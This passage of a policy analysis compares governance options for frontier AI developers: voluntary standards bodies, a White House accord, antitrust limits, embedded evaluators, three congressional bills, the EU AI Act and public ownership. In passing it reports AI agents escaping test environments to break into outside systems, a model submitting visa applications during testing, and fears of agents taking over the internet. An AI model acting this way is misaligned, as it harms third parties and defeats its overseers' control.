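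Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile been discussing an AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

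Anthropic was settling for much less than it wanted. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) had contrasted Hassabis's plan with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers were still undefined in late September. Membership was also unsettled, though the founders had discussed several well-known people as chief executive. The Chinese news service 财联社 pointed out in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) that the authority had not yet won wide acceptance in the industry or agreed with government on how to divide the work. Meta and SpaceX, which also train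 frontier models, were not among the three founders, and Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

A voluntary authority cannot threaten developers the way FINRA threatens brokers who don't pay its fines, because a developer that leaves can still sell its models. It could create a weaker threat by contract. Each member could deposit a large sum and forfeit it for breaking a rule, or big customers could refuse to buy uncertified models. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that comply. None of these measures would stop a company that cared more about reaching a capability first than about the money.

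### Google's government-supervised version

The FARO that Google proposed in June 2026 would keep a federal supervisor, which the Standards Authority lacks. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. A model would initially count as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a measure of dangerous capabilities would later replace that threshold.

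Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check this once a year. At first these audits would be "procedural", meaning they would compare a company's conduct with its own rules without judging the rules. A company that promised to test each model for help with biological weapons could pass even if its test was far too easy. Google expects audits against common technical standards to follow, but only once someone has written them.

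So FARO would have a stronger legal basis than the Standards Authority, but its auditors would have far less reach than FINRA's examiners, who choose what to ask for. Thomas, who proposed a supervised self-regulator for AI in April, thinks enforcement is the least developed part of all these plans. In his version, full-time examiners would audit models at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The self-regulator would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the federal supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. If the self-regulator missed a deadline for writing a rule, the supervisor could write it.

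Thomas also proposes a way to fund the body. He expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, so a staff of 200 would cost $200 million a year, not counting computing power. He would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, with a minimum and maximum set by law, so that no single developer could threaten to cut the budget and Congress couldn't underfund the body.

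Thomas concedes that Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency the same salaries, funding and speed that it has repeatedly allowed in self-regulatory bodies, but says it has never done so.

### The White House Accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 took a third approach, in which each company builds its own system of checks. Mascellino describes four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that these controls work. The company should also have an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

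*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the result "morally binding". He also suggested a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

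The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that now deals with the companies, adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its first concerns was an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links this incident to the task force's first action.

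At its meeting on December 3 the task force agreed dates with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
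| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The Standards Authority, which would certify such auditors, may not exist by then. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

Suppose an auditor reports to the board committee that a developer's monitoring misses a third of the cases in which its agents break into outside systems. The committee should insist on a repair, but if the directors delay it until after a product launch, the accord provides no fine and no appeal outside the company. The company can also choose another auditor when the contract ends. If FINRA's examiners found a comparable fault at a brokerage, they could open a case that the brokerage's directors could not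 close.

The company has reason to fear the government, but officials could use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June, just as easily against a company that had kept every promise in the accord.

### What rivals may agree

Antitrust law makes cooperation between developers risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Violations can be crimes, and a business harmed by one can sue for three times its losses.

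Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restrains competition. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would be making much the same claim.

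The law therefore treats some parts of the Standards Authority's work quite differently from others. Developers can probably agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, since a common test leaves each of them free to compete. An agreement not to train a larger model before summer looks much more like a limit on output. Anthropic's six-week delay raised no such problem because the company acted alone. The coordinated slowdown Hassabis had in mind is probably both the most useful thing an industry body could do in an emergency and the hardest to do legally.

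Companies can also use certification to exclude competitors. In 1980 steel companies packed the annual meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producer responsible was not immune from an antitrust suit. If three AI developers denied a certificate to a cheaper rival, they could expect a similar suit.

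AI companies can reduce their antitrust risk by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. A 2004 law spares standards bodies triple damages, but only if their procedures are open and balanced, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Thomas proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. A permanent exemption would require an act of Congress.

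The Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department and was already investigating several of the accord's signatories. Its head, Andrew Ferguson, helps set the companies' safety deadlines as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, yet his agency could challenge their agreements. Whatever the investigation finds, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep any joint commitment narrow. An informal assurance from Trump's officials would also be a poor substitute for a legal exemption, because Trump has threatened developers that slow down.

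### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders access without waiting for a joint body. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

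OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees its scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This access could matter a good deal. In the earlier example of a dispute over a hospital model, the trustees might hear nothing until after the release, whereas a METR employee inside Anthropic might well learn about the dispute sooner and could publish a report. The assessor could refuse a request to delay the report, but if they agreed to wait three weeks, the model could be on sale before anyone read the warning.

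Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. The law prevents a bank from sending its examiners away, but METR's staff have no legal right to stay. Either AI company can decline to renew their access once any contractual commitments run out. The assessors' best protection is probably the embarrassment a company would face if it did so just after a critical report.

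### Protection for incumbents, or a quick start?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

The concern is reasonable, because large companies can profit from rules that cost everyone money. If a certificate required $50 million of testing, Google would hardly notice, but a small competitor might give up. Rules could also favor companies that keep their model weights private by requiring controls that nobody can maintain once weights are public. Thomas acknowledges that existing members would want to define membership to their own advantage, and he would leave that decision to the supervisor. He adds that for startups training frontier models, the cost of taking part is small compared with the cost of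 computing. That answers the complaint about fees, but his plan would deny voting rights to foreign developers such as Cohere while binding them to the rules.

Supporters of industry bodies can reply that a weak overseer next month may do more good than a strong one in 2029. The electricity industry offers a decent precedent. American utilities set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, and Congress made reliability standards compulsory after a blackout cut off about 50 million people in 2003. The council already had engineers and draft rules when lawmakers wanted them, and its successor now enforces the standards under federal supervision. But the standards had stayed voluntary for almost 40 years, and Congress changed that only after the blackout.

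A voluntary scheme can also take the pressure off lawmakers. When the companies signed the accord, Amodei called it "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time, but they set no date. Starting early would be easier to defend if the founders of the Standards Authority published the powers they wanted the Authority to have and a date by which they would ask Congress to make membership compulsory.

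### How the bodies score

The table applies the five tests, with FINRA as a benchmark.

| Body | Who appoints? | Who pays? | What may it inspect? | What may it order? | Who can abolish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Mostly passes: public majority on the board | Passes: fees are compulsory | Passes: records and testimony | Passes: binding rules and fines | Passes: members cannot |
| FARO | Mixed: industry holds some seats | Depends on whether fees are compulsory | Weak: predefined documents | Partly passes: binding rules, but developers certify themselves | Passes if Congress creates it |
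| Standards Authority | Unsettled | Industry, on terms not yet public | Unsettled | Fails unless members sign binding contracts | Probably fails: the founders could leave |
| Accord auditors | Fails: the company hires them | Fails: the company pays | Unclear: no common rules on access | Fails: they only report | Fails: the company can replace them |
| Embedded assessors | Mostly passes: outside groups employ them, but the company chooses the groups | Partly passes: the groups have other income | Good at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Fails: they can only publish | Fails: the company can end access |

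FINRA is fairly independent of the firms it oversees but less so of the government of the day. Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor of an AI body would be under political control. He would protect the body by giving its board members terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. This would prevent a president from purging the board, but it would also leave voters unable to replace it. The board's independent majority would help choose its own successors, and developers would elect the other members. The official with power to reject the body's rules would still answer to the president.

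## Can a law move decisions to an independent public agency?

A law can take a decision away from a company without the company's consent. Trusts and industry bodies need that consent at some stage, unless a statute compels firms to join, as it does for FINRA. But Congress usually gives such decisions to officials who answer to the president, and since June 2026 it has had very little power to protect those officials from dismissal.

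### What a statute adds

METR's staff work inside Anthropic with the company's permission. Congress could make such access a legal duty, which a court could enforce by ordering a developer to admit inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this case to Senate leaders in September in a letter whose signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." A statute would also bind developers that stay out of voluntary schemes. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California who sponsored one of the bills below, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can make every company accept independent monitors.

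An agency with statutory powers can also forbid a release and punish a company that goes ahead with it, though a small fine may not deter anyone. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a June 2026 draft that set the penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer earning $20 million a day from a new model would make that back in a little over an hour.

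Finally, Congress can fund the agency through taxes or a compulsory levy, so that developers owe the money whatever its inspectors find.

Moving decisions to a public agency works only if the agency has people to do the testing. In a critique of OpenAI's plan for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a legal requirement for approval is only as effective as the centre's capacity to test models allows. If an office needs six weeks to test a model and receives three in a month, it must either delay safe models or approve some it has barely examined.

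A law can also reduce the public's protection. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Assessing a bill therefore means checking which existing powers it would limit as well as which new ones it would create.

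### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
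|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
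| What triggers review? | Audits and safety incidents | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to use a model, inside or outside the company |
| What can the government block? | A model that poses an emergency | Any release without approval | An unacceptably dangerous release |
| Status on December 4, 2026 | July version in House committees; revised version published in November | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |

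The FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most control, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 version covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on the developers that spend the most on AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. Each developer writes a safety framework, and a private verifier licensed by the government checks the developer's work.

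The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Commerce Secretary could use such an order to suspend or restrict a model even if only the developer's own staff were using it. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A hospital break-in that led to ten deaths and $100 million in losses would fall below both thresholds. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Trahan added a category for risks from recursive self-improvement.

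The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft therefore covers decisions about what to build and how fast, which the other two bills mostly leave to executives.

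A private verifier that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, especially if the developer can choose whom to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. That favours SAFE, if the government can recruit good evaluators.

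SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet concerned the next 6 to 12 months. During those 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model but would not have the embedded evaluators whose evidence might justify doing so. FRONTIER and MONITOR face a similar delay in practice, since their tests can't begin until there are enough competent verifiers.

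### One model under the MONITOR Act

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer in the earlier example would need the government's approval before releasing its model, which sometimes helps intruders break into hospital networks. An independent verification organisation would evaluate the model and might find that the new filters, which the developer's own testers disagreed about, fail one time in 50. The regulator in the Commerce Department would then decide whether that was safe enough. If it refused, the developer could not release the model, however confident its chief executive was. The developer could repair the filters and try again, or challenge the refusal in court, where judges generally ask whether an agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, not whether they would have made the same choice.

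A lot depends on whether a company can go ahead if the regulator doesn't answer. In the United States, two large companies that notify the government of a merger can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials step in. A drug company has to wait for the Food and Drug Administration's approval, even if the agency misses its target date. An understaffed AI regulator would allow the release of dangerous models under the merger rule and delay safe ones under the drug rule.

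Approval for release may also come after a developer has used a model internally for months, and a release licence doesn't by itself control that use. SAFE would deal with this by testing models before internal deployment as well.

### The bills' prospects

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that this version went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks and had four cosponsors from both parties. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Energy and Commerce chairman, Brett Guthrie, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill with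 Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one, though the two were still talking in early December.

Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on December 3. SAFE's sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, quotes Beyer as saying that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

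The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. But Trump prefers voluntary rules and could veto a bill. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and so far only one Republican backs any of the three bills.

### Europe already has the powers

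The European Union's AI Act is in force. Lawmakers added its rules for general-purpose models late in the drafting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says they "scrambled" to do so as generative AI took off. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can start by demanding documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the approval before release that the MONITOR Act would require, so the Commission usually has to act after a model is on sale.

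The first investigations may test how far these powers extend. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. The Commission could answer that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents had reached real systems. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover some of the most dangerous things a developer does. SAFE and the July version of FRONTIER would both cover a model still in internal use.

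The Commission is independent of the companies, since the EU budget funds it and no developer can dismiss its members. But it is a political executive. National governments nominate its commissioners, who also run Europe's industrial policy and negotiate trade with the United States. In September 2025, the trade commissioner reportedly held up an antitrust fine on Google because of tensions with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

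The European Commission is much better protected from dismissal than an American regulator. No single government can dismiss it, and the European Parliament can remove it only as a whole and by a two-thirds vote. The Commission's president can, however, require an individual member to resign.

### How Congress used to protect its agencies

For most of the past century, Congress made some agencies independent of the president by putting a group of commissioners in charge and giving them fixed terms that ended in different years, so that a new president could not replace them all at once. It also barred the president from dismissing commissioners without a good reason, so they could rule against the president's friends without losing their jobs. The law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

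Some agencies also have their own revenue. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gets most of its money from interest on its investments and doesn't need an annual budget from Congress.

These protections depend on one another. Fixed terms mean little if the president can end them early, and commissioners who can't be fired still can't do much if someone else cuts off their money. A separate income also fails if the person in charge doesn't want it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by Trump told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

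### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without accusing her of neglect or misconduct. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In that case the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from such dismissals because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

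On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the Court held that Congress cannot limit the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion drew on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, in which James Madison and others endorsed the view that a president may remove executive officers at will, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*.

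The Court did not, however, allow Trump to fire a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. In a May 2025 order, the Court had already called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks. An AI agency could hardly claim that history. It would license products, inspect companies and seek fines, which is much closer to what the FTC does.

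Congress can therefore still create an AI commission with five members and staggered seven-year terms, but a president could dismiss any of them at any time. None of the three bills tries to avoid this. They all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president has always been able to dismiss. Such a regulator would do well on the five tests of independence when measured against the companies, which could not dismiss its head, withhold its money or close it. It would fail the test of appointment when measured against the president.

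CAISI might also be easy to close. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form without an act of Congress, so a secretary could presumably close it the same way. Writing the centre into law would at least mean that only Congress could close it.

### Would a regulator under the White House be worse than private standards?

Critics of public regulation can now seriously argue that if the president controls the regulator, a power to block dangerous models is also a power to punish companies the president dislikes. An industry body may write poor standards, but it has no power to prosecute. The fear of political punishment is easy to understand after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk following a dispute over military uses of its models.

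The regulator might also use its approval to bargain for something unrelated to safety. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order covered only government purchases, but a licensing office could press a similar demand on every model sold in the country. A court might strike down the demand under the First Amendment, but a developer losing $20 million for each day of delay might well change its model rather than sue.

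The reply is that the president already has much of this power. In June, the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models by using an export-control law that was not written for this purpose. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the administration's current framework as effectively a licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company that follows a private standard can still face such orders and unpublished rules. A statute could improve the company's position by requiring public criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, but only if it also limited the informal methods that officials use now.

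The harm a political regulator could do also depends on what happens when it does nothing. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, inaction can keep a model off the market, which suits a vindictive president. Under a law that relies on emergency orders, such as FRONTIER, the model stays on sale unless the regulator acts, which suits a president who wants AI companies to move fast and doesn't want to hear about the risks. Trump has shown both tendencies, forcing one company to withdraw its models and threatening others for slowing down. To guard against both, a legislature could require approval but let a developer go to court for a quick decision if the regulator missed a deadline.

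The two kinds of failure also differ in severity. If the regulator wrongly blocks a safe model, the developer loses money and can appeal. If it wrongly approves a dangerous one, the public is often no worse off than under private standards, since the company wanted to release the model anyway. The public would be worse off if the approval protected the developer from lawsuits or prevented a state from acting. Provisions that do either therefore deserve more attention than where the regulator sits within government.

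SAFE's liability rules would help here, because a hospital harmed by a model could sue the developer regardless of the Commerce Secretary's opinion of it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other duties real consequences. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no court could compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

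State law can provide an earlier check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explained that the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports for frontier models. Trahan's revision instead sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. In November, California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If they became law, the president could not dismiss the state officials who enforced them.

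## Would public ownership make AI independent of private interests?

Public ownership would change who owns an AI developer, whereas regulation limits what the owners may do with it. People use "public ownership" for four quite different arrangements, and only some of them would change who makes decisions.

| Arrangement | How it works | Do economic rights move? | Do control rights move? |
|---|---|---|---|
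| Minority stake | A government holds some of a developer's shares | Yes, in proportion | Rarely |
| Dividend fund | A fund holds shares and pays citizens from the returns | Yes | Only if the fund has enough votes and may use them |
| Nationalisation | The state takes over the whole company | Yes | Yes |
| Publicly built alternative | A public institution trains its own model | No | Only over the new model |

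### What the companies have offered

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At $1.75 trillion, roughly the company's value after its first day of trading, that stake is worth about $87 billion. The shares carry no general voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company also wholly owns the fund, so it controls the shares' economic rights until the fund gives something away. The fund might donate to non-profits or pay people directly, for example if many lose their jobs to AI.

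The board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, but it doesn't have to. After one such rise, the fund could hold 7%. If the fund gave shares to the public, those shares would probably become voting shares, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says non-voting shares generally convert when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. The founders could still outvote all the new holders together.

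Altman's idea would give the US government shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the $42.6 billion figure on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and reports that the government would pay no cash. Divided among 340 million Americans, the stake comes to a one-time sum of about $125 each.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute a 5% stake to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. That fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend ($1,000 in 2025), but the dividend gives them no say in how oil companies operate. Similarly, OpenAI's foundation would still appoint all of OpenAI's directors, whoever held the 5%.

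*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. The financial return can also be large. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government took 9.9% of the company in August 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). But the government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the existing directors on most matters. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government looked like a publicity stunt. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

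Musk would bypass the government and give every American child one SpaceX share, a gift that VandeHei and Allen value at $10.5 billion, or a little over $140 for each of about 73 million children. Parents would have to vote together in very large numbers to influence SpaceX, and many would probably sell, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Musk has not explained how the distribution would work.

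### Half of Anthropic for $875 billion

A government could try to buy control of an AI company instead of waiting to be given shares. Half of Anthropic's shares would cost about $875 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, close to what the United States spent on defence in 2025. The actual cost would be higher, because buying that many shares would push up the price.

The government would then be entitled to half of any dividends, but the trust and the founders would still choose every director.

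Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic without controlling it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their holdings at 14.6% and 13.4%, none of which carry a general vote. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have more useful rights, through contracts that govern when the company can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic, but a government that rents out computing power could write safety conditions into the lease for far less than $875 billion.

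The US government could also ask for a golden share, which carries a veto but no claim on profits. It obtained one in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. That share lets the president block decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of dangerous models, and would cost almost nothing. But the developer would have to agree to it, or Congress would have to impose it. If the president held the veto, as at U.S. Steel, it would be independent of the company but controlled by the government of the day.

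### Half of every class of share

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, published a bill that would take a 50% stake in each large AI company without paying for it. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a company with 100 shares would create 100 more and hand them to the Treasury. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

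The bill takes half of each class of share and overrides any conflicting provision in a company's charter. At Anthropic, the Treasury would receive a second founders' share and a second trust share, which $875 billion could not buy because neither is for sale. On the plainest reading, the public fund would cast 25.05% of the general vote through the founders' class and 24.95% through the ordinary shares, for a total of exactly half. It would also have half the votes that fill the trust's four seats.

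With half the votes, the fund could block any new director but could not elect one alone. Sanders promised in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation on each company's board, but the bill requires only that the fund obtain as many seats as its shares allow. Under Delaware law, directors generally stay until shareholders elect a successor, so a tie would favour the sitting directors. The fund would therefore have to bargain for its seats, though from a strong position.

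A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. Its representatives on company boards could put public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Of the 2026 ownership proposals that specify how the public's shares would be voted, this one would transfer the most control.

One serious gap is that the commission would be barred from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. It might own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic and still be unable to make both slow down together, even though the ability to do that is the strongest safety reason for having one owner. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every representative must pursue the same goals. If the ban cannot be enforced, the commission could arrange a joint pause in an emergency, but it could also direct most of the industry for worse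 reasons.

The commission might also struggle to understand the companies. Its staff could earn no more than a senior federal pay grade of under $200,000, less than a fifth of what Thomas expects a good AI safety engineer to cost. Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the advertising business that helps fund it.

The commissioners would probably not be independent of the president. The bill, which Sanders published 11 days before *Trump v. Slaughter*, copies the protection from dismissal that the Federal Trade Commission had until that ruling. A body that voted half the shares in the AI industry would struggle to argue that it exercised no executive power. The president would have to choose replacements from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, which gives some protection, but very little when the president's own party controls Congress.

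The promised payments are uncertain too. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual payout of 5% would provide more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders conceded that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Under Altman's model, a 5% stake in the same companies would yield about $100 per person a year on equally hopeful assumptions.

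Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and in the next Congress it could face the same veto as the bills on regulation. Trump has spoken favorably about giving the public "pieces" of the AI industry, but he has not endorsed giving a commission half the votes.

### What nationalisation would take

Some critics think a half stake is too little. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. Full nationalisation would remove private owners, but it would need a statute, a lot of money and the cooperation of the people who build the models.

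A president could not bring AI companies into public ownership without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. Milder schemes face the same obstacle. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order cannot create a sovereign wealth fund.

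Congress would then have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Courts usually set that compensation at market value. Anthropic at $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at its March valuation would together cost about $2.6 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year, not counting Google, Meta or SpaceX. Sanders's bill avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax. The companies would almost certainly sue, arguing that a tax of half a company amounts to a taking, and the government could lose.

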